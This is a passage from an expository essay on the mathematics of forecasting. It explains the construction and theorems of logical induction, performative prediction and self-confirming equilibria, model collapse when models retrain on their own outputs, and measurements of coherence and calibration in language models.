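- The size of its order must vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in a price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale.

Without the time limit on traders, no reasoner could satisfy the criterion, because a trader could beat her by knowing a single logical fact that she doesn't. With the limit, she only has to guard against traders who can find her mistakes quickly. Polynomial time is convenient but not essential, and a stricter limit on the traders would allow faster but less capable reasoners.

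Whether a trader is winning depends on the value of its cash and tickets in every "world" that the theorems listed so far leave open. A world is any way of calling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the prices if these values, over all days and all open worlds, never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit. This definition counts profits even on tickets that never pay out. Suppose arithmetic can prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader buys ten tickets on φ at 20 cents and ten on ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "φ or ψ" appears on the list, the tickets are worth at least $10 in every open world.

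A sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sequence a logical inductor if it is also computable, and their main theorem is that one exists for every deductive process.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The proof constructs a program that simulates the traders and chooses its prices in response to them. Start with one trader and one sentence. Let T(p) be the number of tickets that the trader buys at price p, with a negative number for sales. The program looks for a price that the following adjustment leaves unchanged:

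$$p \;\mapsto\; \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ p + T(p))\big).$$

The adjustment raises the price if the trader is buying and lowers it if the trader is selling, but always keeps it between 0 and 1. Because T is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the adjustment leaves at least one price unchanged, and the same is true for any finite number of sentences at once. At such a price the trader either does nothing, buys at $1, or sells at $0, and none of these can make a profit. The program can only approximate this price, so the trader can gain a little, but at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day n. The total gain stays below $1 no matter how many days pass.

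The program combines the many traders into one. Suppose that at price p, one trader buys 0.9 − p tickets and another, with half the weight, buys 0.3 − p. Their combined order is zero at a price of 0.7, where the first buys 0.2 tickets and the second sells 0.4, which counts as 0.2 at half weight. The price is an average of the two traders' opinions, 0.9 and 0.3, weighted by how much each can bet.

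The full algorithm makes a numbered list of all polynomial-time traders. For each one it creates copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and shrinks a copy's trades whenever they might lose more than its budget. The kth trader's copy with budget b has a weight of $2^{-k-b}$ in a single firm, and the program sets its prices against this firm. If G is what one copy wins before weighting, then the firm's total winnings are at least $2^{-k-b}G - 2$, because the weighted budgets of all the copies add up to $2. But the program never lets the firm win more than $1 in total, so

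$$G \le 3 \times 2^{k+b}.$$

Therefore, no copy can win without limit. If a trader exploited the prices, one of its copies would have a large enough budget to win without limit, so no trader exploits them.

### Coherence before the proof arrives

The theorems about logical inductors assume that the deductive process lists the consequences of a consistent set of axioms. The first, limit coherence, is that the price of every sentence converges, and that the final prices $P_\infty$ obey the laws of probability:

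- $P_\infty(\phi) = 1$ if the axioms prove φ, and 0 if they refute it.
- $P_\infty(\phi \text{ or } \psi) = P_\infty(\phi) + P_\infty(\psi)$ if the axioms prove that φ and ψ can't both be true.

Each part holds because a trader could otherwise get rich. If a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy at 40 and sell at 60. If a theorem's price settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof, then buy a ticket every day and make 10 cents on each.

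Demski's 2012 method also reaches coherence in the limit. Logical inductors also become approximately coherent before the proofs arrive. Take k sequences of claims that a program can write out in polynomial time, and suppose that, at every place n, the axioms prove that exactly one of the k claims is true. Then

$$P_n(\phi_n^1) + \dots + P_n(\phi_n^k) \to 1 .$$

It matters that the same n appears in the day and in the claim. Suppose the slow program from earlier takes $10^n$ days to handle the number n. Once n is large enough, the prices of its two possible outputs must still sum to nearly $1 on day n. If both prices were $1, a trader could sell both tickets for a total of $2 and pay out only $1 when the program finished.

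A similar result covers sequences in which every claim is a theorem. The price of the nth claim on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy receiving a stream of unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy starts to believe the new ones before he can prove them.

Neither result applies to the digits of pi, where no simple rule separates true claims from false ones. There is a theorem about frequencies for such claims. Suppose the axioms can decide every claim in a sequence and a proportion p of the claims are true. Suppose also that no polynomial-time rule, even one that uses the prices, can pick out an infinite selection with a different proportion. Then $P_n(\phi_n)$ approaches p. If the far digits of pi are as unpredictable as they look, which nobody has proved, the price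 of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The person who gave it 0.91 would lose an average of 81 cents per ticket to a trader who sold her one for every digit.

### Calibration

A logical inductor's calibration is harder to measure than its coherence. Suppose a list of claims comes in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the claims in each block are all true if the block's own very distant digit of pi is even, and all false otherwise. A reasoner who can't compute the digits should give each claim a probability of 0.5. But the block of 1,000 makes up 90% of the list up to that point, so at least 90% of the claims so far are true if its digit is even, and at most 10% are true if it is odd. The next block may reverse this, and the frequency of true claims never settles.

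The calibration theorem allows for such cases. It applies to any sequence of claims that a program can write out in polynomial time and that the axioms can decide. Pick out the claims whose price on their own day lies between a and b, and suppose that there are infinitely many. If the frequency of true claims among them converges, it converges to a value from a to b. If it doesn't converge, it still comes arbitrarily close, infinitely often, to some value in that range. (The edges of the range have to be slightly soft, so that claims near a or b count in part.)

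A stronger theorem, unbiasedness from feedback, holds even for the blocks. An examiner gives the nth claim a weight $w_n$ between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. She may choose them by any polynomial-time rule that depends continuously on the prices so far. Let $v_n$ be 1 if the axioms prove the nth claim and 0 if they refute it. Then

$$\frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i\,\big(P_i(\phi_i) - v_i\big)}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i} \;\to\; 0,$$

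provided that she leaves enough time between the claims she tests. Precisely, all the claims with a positive weight must lie at places f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, where f is strictly increasing, f(n) is greater than n, and a program can compute f(n) in a time polynomial in f(n) itself. It must also be possible to compute the answer to the claim at f(n) in a time proportional to f(n + 1). In other words, a fast program can settle each test claim before the next one comes up. With the blocks, she could test one claim from each, skipping blocks whenever the last answer took too long to compute.

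Prices can't stay biased. Suppose the reasoner gives 0.6 to every claim in a sequence, 80% of the claims turn out to be true, and each answer comes out before the next claim. A trader buys one ticket on each. In ten typical trades, it gains 40 cents eight times and loses 60 cents twice, for a profit of $2. If the frequency settles at 80%, an unlucky start can put the trader behind by only a limited amount, and its profits then grow without limit. The criterion forbids this kind of exploitation. Nobody has to notice the bias, because "buy a ticket whenever the price is near 60 cents" is simple enough to have been on the algorithm's list of traders from the start.

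The trader succeeds only if it gets the answers in time. If they come later and later while it keeps buying every day, its unsettled tickets accumulate. In some world not yet ruled out, all of those tickets are worthless, so its possible losses have no limit and the definition doesn't count it as exploiting the market. This is why the condition about feedback is needed.

These theorems are about a logical inductor's actual record, whereas Dawid's theorem shows only that a forecaster is certain, by her own probabilities, that she will be calibrated. The theorems hold for every logical inductor, whatever prices it started with.

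Logical induction is consistent with the result that an adversary can make any fixed forecasting rule fail the high–low test. Belot's adversary makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. To do the same in arithmetic, one can use a technique of Kurt Gödel's to write, for each day, a sentence that is true exactly if its own price that day is below 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents, and the share of true sentences comes back to about half infinitely often. The prices still fail the high–low test. A trader could make a fortune by buying below 50 cents and selling otherwise, but the continuity rule forbids switching abruptly at exactly 50 cents. Foster and Vohra's forecaster escaped the adversary by picking her forecast at random, and the traders' inability to react sharply to small price differences has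 a similar effect.

### What a logical inductor expects of its own future prices

A logical inductor computes its prices for each future day, so its tickets can be about those prices too. The inductor's expected value on day n for a quantity X between 0 and 1, written $E_n[X]$, is the average of its probabilities for "X > 0", "X > 1/n", and so on up to "X > (n−1)/n".

The theorem of no expected net update is a version of the rule that a rational reasoner's expected future belief equals her present one. For every sequence of claims that a program can write out in polynomial time, and every future day f(n) of the kind described above,

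$$P_n(\phi_n) - E_n\big[P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)\big] \to 0 .$$

The axioms must be strong enough to describe computations, as those of Peano arithmetic are. A coherent reasoner always obeys the rule exactly, whereas a logical inductor eventually obeys it approximately. If the inductor gives a conjecture a probability of 30%, it doesn't expect that probability to be higher next year, though it may well expect it to be different.

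Self-trust concerns what the present price would be given information about the future one. Let $p_n$ be any threshold that a fast program can compute from the prices so far. Let $H_n$ be 0 if the future price $P_{f(n)}(\phi_n)$ is at or below the threshold and 1 if it is above by more than a small margin, rising steadily in between. Write $[\phi_n]$ for the quantity that is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Then, under the same conditions,

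$$E_n\big[\,[\phi_n] \cdot H_n\,\big] \;\ge\; p_n \cdot E_n[H_n]$$

apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero. If $E_n[H_n]$ doesn't itself shrink towards zero, dividing both sides by it gives the usual reading. Suppose that a conjecture's price is 30 cents today. Given that its price will be above 95 cents next year, its probability today is at least about 0.95.

The soft margin matters for self-referential claims, such as a sentence that is true exactly if its price next year is below 50 cents. If that price is exactly 50 cents, the sentence is false, so its probability today given that information should be near 0 rather than 0.5. With the soft margin, the theorem doesn't require trust in such a case.

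Neither theorem implies that future prices will be more accurate, since a reasoner who never changed any of her probabilities, and knew that she wouldn't, would satisfy both. It is reasonable to trust a logical inductor's later prices because the deductive process has proved more theorems by then, and because any bias a trader can exploit must eventually disappear.

### The part of external evidence

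The deductive process adds theorems to the list whatever the prices are. Raising the price of a conjecture doesn't help anyone prove it, just as Vera's forecast doesn't change the reading of a rain gauge. The process therefore provides external evidence, even if the reasoner runs it herself, because checking a proof line by line gives the same result whether or not she believes the conclusion.

A logical inductor exists even for a deductive process that never lists any theorems. Its prices still become coherent with respect to "and", "or" and "not", so the prices of "1 + 1 = 2" and its negation end up summing to 1. But the price of "1 + 1 = 2" settles strictly between 0 and 1, because logical inductors never become certain of a sentence that the listed statements neither prove nor disprove. Guarding against exploitation is therefore enough to make the reasoner coherent in this sense, but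 she needs the listed theorems to learn arithmetic.

False axioms do more harm than missing ones. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then by a theorem of Gödel's, adding the false statement "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" as an axiom leaves it consistent. A logical inductor working from the extended system comes to give the false statement a probability of 1. The calibration theorems still hold, because they count a claim as true if the axioms prove it.

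The axioms of arithmetic neither prove nor disprove that the coin from the beginning landed heads. The price of "heads" therefore settles strictly between 0 and 1, and no later theorem about numbers will move it to 0 or 1. The inductor can't look at the coin itself, but if someone else does, it can condition on the result. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its conditional prices again form a logical inductor.

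### How long it takes

All these guarantees concern what happens eventually, so none covers a particular day. A logical inductor would still be one if every price were set to 0 on day 23, because the criterion allows any finite number of bad days. There is also no general way to compute how long to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no program can compute, for each theorem, a day after which its price will stay above 99 cents, a day after which it will stay above 99.9 cents, and so on. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence is a theorem, which is impossible.

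The construction's limit on winnings indicates how long the delay could be. With a budget of $1, the hundredth trader on the list can win up to 3 × 2¹⁰¹ dollars, or about 8 × 10³⁰. If it gains 20 cents from each mispriced claim, the proof alone allows about 4 × 10³¹ mispriced claims before that bias has to stop. This is an upper bound, and prices might improve much sooner, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

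The algorithm is also far too slow to use, because it simulates a growing collection of traders and searches for suitable prices by brute force. It has no way to focus its computation on a particular claim that somebody needs to know about. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

Because a program can compute a logical inductor's prices, Sawin and Demski's result implies that the inductor can't also become certain of every true general law. For example, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. A logical inductor comes to expect that each search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic will fail, however long, but its price for the claim that no search will ever find one always settles below $1.

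### Changing beliefs without a new observation

Dawid's miscalibrated forecaster couldn't coherently correct herself, because strict Bayesians change their beliefs only by conditioning on something learned for certain. A logical inductor doesn't follow that rule. Its price for a claim can change on a day when no relevant theorem has been proved, because a trader has had more time to find a pattern in earlier theorems.

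Demski defends such changes in *Radical Probabilism*, a 2020 essay named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's position that experience can shift a person's probabilities without making her certain of anything. Demski argues that a reasoner should avoid belief changes she could have predicted, but that an unpredictable change can be rational even if it doesn't come from conditioning on an observation. In one well-known example from science, astronomers had known for decades about a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't explain. When Einstein found that general relativity explained it, physicists rightly counted the drift as strong evidence for his theory, although nobody had observed anything new. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how well logical inductors handle such cases.

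Giving up conditioning means losing a rule that specifies exactly what a reasoner should believe tomorrow if she learns a given fact. The logical induction criterion applies only to her whole infinite sequence of beliefs. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge that how their algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent, and suggest that clearer principles for day-to-day changes may exist.

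In *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017), Vanessa Kosoy later extended the idea from mathematics to ordinary forecasting, using a similar market with theories that describe only part of the world. If a theory on her list correctly predicts the weather on even days but makes no predictions for odd days, the market's forecasts come to match the theory's on even days. A Bayesian would have to assign a probability for every odd day before using that theory.

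Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach from beliefs to choices in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Choices add a difficulty because an agent sees only the reward of the option it takes. The theory replaces traders with hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts its reward. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects to get, the agent can reject it only after following its recommendations often enough to find that the rewards fall short.

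## What happens when a system's outputs shape the data it learns from?

Unlike Vera's rain forecasts, many forecasts affect the events they predict. If a well-known analyst predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money, which may cause the bank to fail.

Suppose a rating agency publishes a yearly probability of failure for each of several hundred similar small banks. If the published probability is below 0.5, depositors stay calm and one bank in ten fails. If it is 0.5 or more, depositors withdraw their money and nine in ten fail. An agency that always publishes 0.1 is calibrated, and so is one that always publishes 0.9. Both are coherent if they assign the remaining probability to survival, and both have a Brier score of 0.09.

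The agency can't tell from its record which forecast is preferable. The count of failures is good evidence of what happens after the published forecast, but little evidence of what would have happened after a different one. After years of publishing 0.9, the agency has seen nine banks in ten fail every year and has no data on what depositors do after a low forecast. It could find out by publishing 0.1 for a few banks picked at random. An agency that publishes 0.1 could run the opposite test only by ruining some banks.

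### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative if they influence the outcomes they are about. One of their examples is a bank that judges a loan applicant risky, charges a high interest rate and so makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people act on the predictions of a model with parameters θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a data point z, such as its squared error, then its performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

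$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\; \ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one brings about:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\; \ell(z;\theta).$$

Retraining a stable model on fresh data therefore gives back the same model.

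For a single published probability q, let c(q) be the chance of the event after that forecast. With squared error, the best forecast for the resulting data is c(q), so q is stable exactly when c(q) = q. In other words, a stable forecast is a calibrated one. The performative risk is

$$\mathrm{PR}(q) = (q - c(q))^2 + c(q)\,(1 - c(q)).$$

Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score includes terms for calibration error and outcome uncertainty. Unlike a weather forecaster, a performative forecaster, whose forecasts influence the outcome, can lower the outcome uncertainty by making the event more predictable.

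Forecasters who can't affect the outcome minimize their expected Brier score, or risk, by reporting their true beliefs, but those who can affect it can sometimes do better by exaggerating. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a critic forecasts whether shows will sell out, and her forecasts sell tickets. If she publishes a probability q, the chance of selling out is c(q) = 0.6 + 0.2q. Her only calibrated forecast is 0.75, which has a risk of 0.1875. If she publishes 0.83 instead, the chance of selling out rises only to 0.77, so she is miscalibrated, but her risk falls to 0.183, the lowest possible.

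Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss is well behaved. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that the gap can be large without such conditions. In a version of the bank example where four banks in ten fail after a low forecast, publishing 0.4 is stable, with a risk of 0.24, and so is publishing 0.9, with a risk of 0.09. Miller and colleagues develop methods for minimising performative risk directly. An agency that did so here would publish 0.9 and cause 50 more failures per 100 banks than publishing 0.4 would, because "optimal" refers only to forecast accuracy.

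### When does repeated retraining converge?

A common response to changing data is to retrain on the data that resulted from using the last model. For a single probability scored by squared error, each new forecast is then c(p), the probability of the event when the previous forecast p was made. A critic who starts at 0.5 moves to 0.7, then 0.74, then 0.748, and her distance from 0.75 shrinks to a fifth each time.

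The general theorem of Perdomo and colleagues has three constants:

- ε limits how far the data distribution moves when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss as the parameters vary.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, as either the parameters or the data vary.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For a single probability and squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that any change in the forecast changes the chance of the event by a smaller amount. The critic meets this condition because the chance of the event she forecasts moves by a fifth as much as her forecast.

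The bank example violates the condition because raising the forecast even slightly past 0.5 raises the chance of failure from 0.1 to 0.9. Retraining still settles, but the final forecast depends on the first one. An agency that starts at 0.3 ends at 0.1, and one that starts at 0.6 ends at 0.9. In other cases, retraining never settles. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that matches Belot's adversary, who makes it rain exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever. No forecast is stable, and a forecast of 0.5 has the lowest risk.

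Even a very strict comparison of forecasts with outcomes can fail to determine which stable forecast to choose. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) constructs predictors that shape the data and yet match it so well that no fast program can tell predicted outcomes from real ones. The paper also discusses whether such predictors are valuable, and describes a stable predictor as one that its own data can't refute. That description fits both the agency that publishes 0.9 and the one that publishes 0.1.

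### False beliefs that nobody tests

The forecast of 0.9 is at least accurate once the agency publishes it. A false belief can also last indefinitely if the person who holds it never acts in a way that would show it to be false.

Game theorists call one form of this a self-confirming equilibrium, which Fudenberg and Levine (1993) define in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. Each player's strategy is a best response to his beliefs about the other players, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play, though they may be wrong about situations that never arise. A Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, is stricter because each strategy must be a best response to what the others would actually do.

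A lender might believe that 40% of applicants with low credit scores would default, when the true figure is 5%. Each $100 loan earns $10 if the borrower repays and loses $90 if not. The lender therefore expects to lose $30 on average on each of these loans and refuses them all, when they would earn $5 on average. Its forecasts for the customers it accepts may be perfectly calibrated, but it never sees whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, so no outcome contradicts its belief about them.

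Fifty trial loans would show the lender that its estimate is wrong, since it expects 20 defaults and would see two or three. But it also expects the trial to cost $1,500, so it has no reason to run one unless it assigns some probability to being wrong.

Reasoning can sometimes correct such a belief without a trial. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) develops a stricter version of the concept in which players also use what they know about one another's payoffs. If the lender believes that applicants would lose their homes by defaulting, it has reason to doubt the 40% figure before making a single loan. This correction comes from comparing two of the lender's beliefs, and it works only if the belief about the homes is true.

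The economist Robert Lucas warned that patterns in past data may break down once a government changes its policy to exploit them. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, trace this problem to false beliefs about untested situations, which they call "superstitions." The rating agency may have a superstition too. If it always publishes 0.9 and believes that nine banks in ten would fail whatever it published, its record supports both the accurate forecast and the false belief.

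### Refitting a model to its own samples

A model can also generate all of its own training data. Suppose men's heights in some country follow a normal distribution with a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, and a model starts with exactly these figures. We draw N heights from the model, fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood (choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable), and repeat the process with the new distribution.

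The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the sample from its own mean. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the mean of the distribution it came from. Since the sample mean has a variance of σ²/N, the expected result is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})^2\right] = \sigma^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{N} = \left(1-\frac1N\right)\sigma^2 .$$

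After k rounds, the expected variance is therefore (1 − 1/N)ᵏ times the original. With N = 100, about 37% is left after 100 rounds, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.2 cm. The model's estimate of the share of very tall men falls faster than the standard deviation. About 1 man in 44 is actually taller than 189 cm, but with this smaller standard deviation and an unchanged mean, the model would put it at about 1 in 2,000.

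The mean also drifts, because each round moves it to the mean of a random sample. Its expected squared distance from 175 cm grows by exactly as much as the expected variance shrinks. The mean is typically 5 to 6 cm off after 100 rounds and about 7 cm off in the end, when the model has almost no spread. Pooled over many runs, the simulated heights still have the right mean and spread, but each run ends with a model that puts nearly all its probability near a different wrong height.

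Dividing by N − 1 instead of N removes the downward bias but doesn't prevent the collapse. Each round now multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but the variance still tends to shrink over many rounds because a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves only 75%. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that with this correction the variance still goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected squared distance between the model and the original distribution grows without limit. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally find in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, so with a million samples per round it would take something like a million rounds.

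The same happens to a yes-or-no probability. Suppose a model correctly gives rain a probability of 0.2, generates 100 days of weather from it, and takes the share of wet days as its new probability. If it keeps repeating this, it will eventually generate only wet days or only dry ones, and its probability will then stay at 1 or 0. Suresh and colleagues show that the probability of ending at 1 equals the starting value, so this model has a 0.8 chance of becoming certain of dry weather and a 0.2 chance of becoming certain of rain. Its Brier score on real days, where lower is better, starts at 0.16 and ends at 0.2 if it is certain of dry weather or 0.8 if it is certain of rain. The expected final score is 0.32, twice the starting score.

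In every round, the model's probability exactly matches the frequency in its latest training data, so a calibration test on those data would detect no error. The average over many runs also stays at 0.2, as it should when there is no new information. The chance of rain in the generated data always equals the forecast, so every forecast is stable in the sense used in performative prediction, and the model has no tendency to recover from an unlucky sample. If part of each batch were real weather data, the chance of rain in the batch would change by less than the forecast, and only the true probability would be stable.

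Rare items disappear first. Suresh and colleagues also study a toy language in which each word is drawn independently. A word that appeared λ times in the original text survives k rounds with probability at least 1 − exp(−λ/k). Over ten rounds, a word that appeared 100 times therefore has more than a 99.99% chance of surviving, while the guaranteed chance for a word that appeared once is only about 10%.

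### Model collapse in language models

Shumailov and colleagues named the general problem model collapse. In the early stage, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In the late stage, it converges to a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variety. They identify three sources of error that build up over generations: samples are finite, the model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and the training procedure may not find the best fit.

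In one experiment, researchers took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Each later generation started from a pretrained model and learned from text written by the previous generation. When the researchers kept none of the original articles, the later models' perplexity was 20 to 28 points worse. When they mixed a random 10% of the original data into every generation, performance declined only slightly.

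The later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some passages that the first model would never have produced. Given a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes how recursively trained language models can remain fluent while their factual accuracy declines, so fluent text is poor evidence that a model has kept its knowledge.

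Part of the narrowing probably came from how Shumailov and colleagues generated the text. They used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling from the model's probabilities, so it would favour common phrasing even if every model were a perfect copy of the last.

### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected to the assumption that each generation's data replace the earlier data. On the internet, they argue, generated text piles up next to what people have already written. They compared the two arrangements by training language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories. When each new batch of stories replaced the last, the models' error on held-out original stories rose with every generation. When the new stories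 joined the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. (The original stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment concerns keeping the original data, whoever wrote them.)

They explain the difference with linear regression, fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let $E_1$ be the expected squared error of the first fit. Earlier work had shown that, if each round's data replace the last, the error after n rounds is $nE_1$. If all the data accumulate, it is

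$$E_1\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) \;\le\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,E_1 \approx 1.64\,E_1 .$$

When batches accumulate, the batch from round i makes up 1/i of the data when it arrives. Its noise therefore shifts the fit 1/i as much as it would if the batch replaced all earlier data, and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. After 100 rounds, the squared error is 100 times $E_1$ with replacement and 1.63 times $E_1$ with accumulation, where $E_1$ is the error after one round. More data alone doesn't keep the error bounded. If each round uses a dataset as large as the accumulated one but made up entirely of the latest model's outputs, the error grows more slowly than with replacement but still without limit.

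Gerstgrasser and colleagues had less success with images of faces. Accumulation slowed the rise in error without stopping it, and the generated faces kept major features such as gender but lost details such as glasses. In their theory, "collapse" means the error grows without limit, whereas Shumailov and colleagues also use the word for the loss of rare cases. A generator that stops producing glasses can have collapsed only in the second sense, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

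*What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that several later studies confirmed that the error stays bounded when developers keep the original data. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a bounded error can still be worse than the error from training on the original data alone. It cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which accumulating generated data produced a worse final model than training only on real data.

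Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, calculate how much a model of a normal distribution can degrade when it learns from its own outputs. If the model starts from $n_r$ real samples and then adds only its own outputs to the pool, the expected squared error of its mean never falls below the initial $\sigma^2/n_r$ and never exceeds twice that. With 100 real heights, the error starts at 0.49 cm² and stays below 0.98 cm², and the model keeps at least 98% of the true variance on average. When generated heights replace the real ones, the squared error approaches 49 cm² and the variance goes to zero, so keeping the original data prevents nearly all the damage in this setting.

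If some fixed share of each round's new data is real, the error does shrink to zero, even though the model isn't told which samples are real. It shrinks very slowly when most of the new data are generated. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on small photographs. With no new real images, its quality never rose above its first-round level and never collapsed, as the theory predicts. When some of the new images were real but most were generated, quality improved and then stopped improving, which the theory doesn't predict.

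Other work sounds more pessimistic. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise warns that a small proportion can cause collapse. The conflict with Turgeman and Tirer seems to come from different assumptions about the synthetic data. If one height in a thousand came from a source that always added 10 cm, the estimated mean would stay 0.01 cm too high no matter how much data arrived. In Turgeman and Tirer's setting, the generated samples improve as the model does, so there is no such fixed error. Neural networks probably fall in between, since they have limitations that more data doesn't remove. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier studies that the outcome depends not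 only on recursion but also on the quality of the first model, the share of real data kept and how the dataset grows.

Unlike in the simple cases above, people often choose among generated samples in practice, for example by publishing a model's best answers and deleting the rest. Those choices can add information from outside the system, but selection can also make matters worse. *Screening Collapse* cites a 2026 result by Qiao and colleagues that biased selection speeds up the collapse, and one by Wu and colleagues that linear models gradually lose the true signal when they are repeatedly refit to pseudo-labels, which are their own predictions treated as correct. A majority-vote reward favors the answer the model gives most often, and models trained on such a reward can also collapse.

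## How far do coherence and calibration come apart in current language models?

When a model learns from its own answers, the result depends partly on how coherent and well calibrated it was to begin with. Researchers have measured both, mostly on models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Three conditions for coherent confidence

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, argue that calibration is too weak a standard for a language model's confidence. A model that gives its overall success rate as its confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, just as Ruth was when she forecast the base rate every day. They set three conditions instead:

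- Structural coherence is another name for probabilistic coherence. Confidence in the rival answers to a question should sum to 1. Confidence in a two-step question should equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second step given the first.
- Faithfulness means that confidence stays the same when someone rewords the question or the answer, which is a form of invariance.
- Usefulness means that confidence is calibrated, and higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

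Matta and colleagues call the resulting tests CoherenceBench. Their main experiments used Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before answering. They sampled 16 answers to each question and measured confidence in three ways. They asked the model how probable its answer was. They also asked it whether the answer was true or false, and compared the probabilities it gave to those two words. Finally, they computed agreement, the share of the 16 answers that matched.

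| Measure of confidence | Calibration gap | Right answer ranked above wrong | Distance of sum from 1 | Gap on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.78 | 56% | 5.06 | 0.06 |
| "True" against "False" | 0.70 | 60% | 4.13 | 0.27 |
| Agreement | 0.25 | 83% | 0 | 0.26 |

The calibration gap is the root-mean-square difference between confidence and the share of right answers. Its square is roughly the calibration error in Murphy's decomposition, so the stated probabilities had a calibration error of about 0.6, more than twice Otto's 0.25. The next column gives the chance that a random right answer gets more confidence than a random wrong one. A model that was guessing would score 50%.

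The model's stated probabilities were close to 1 for almost every answer. If it gives six different answers in 16 attempts and is nearly certain of each, its probabilities sum to almost 6, which leaves it open to a large Dutch book. The same near-certainty makes the model look coherent on two-step questions, because the product of two probabilities near 1 is also near 1. Agreement always sums to 1 because it is the share of attempts that gave each answer.

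### How often do easier questions get lower confidence?

In CoherenceBench's best-known result, the model was less confident on the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time. The harder question has two steps, such as "Where was the author of this novel born?" The easier question gives the correct answer to the first step and asks only for the second. Anyone who can answer the whole question can answer the second step, so confidence should be at least as high on the easier question. The result measures whether the model's confidence levels agree with each other.

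That reasoning holds only if the model already had the first step right. Suppose it wrongly believes that a famous Irish writer wrote the novel, and answers "Ireland" 15 times out of 16. When it learns the real author's name, which it barely recognises, its most common answer appears only 6 times. The test counts this as a violation, but a coherent reasoner can become less confident after learning a surprising fact. Some of the 31% may therefore reflect mistakes about the first step.

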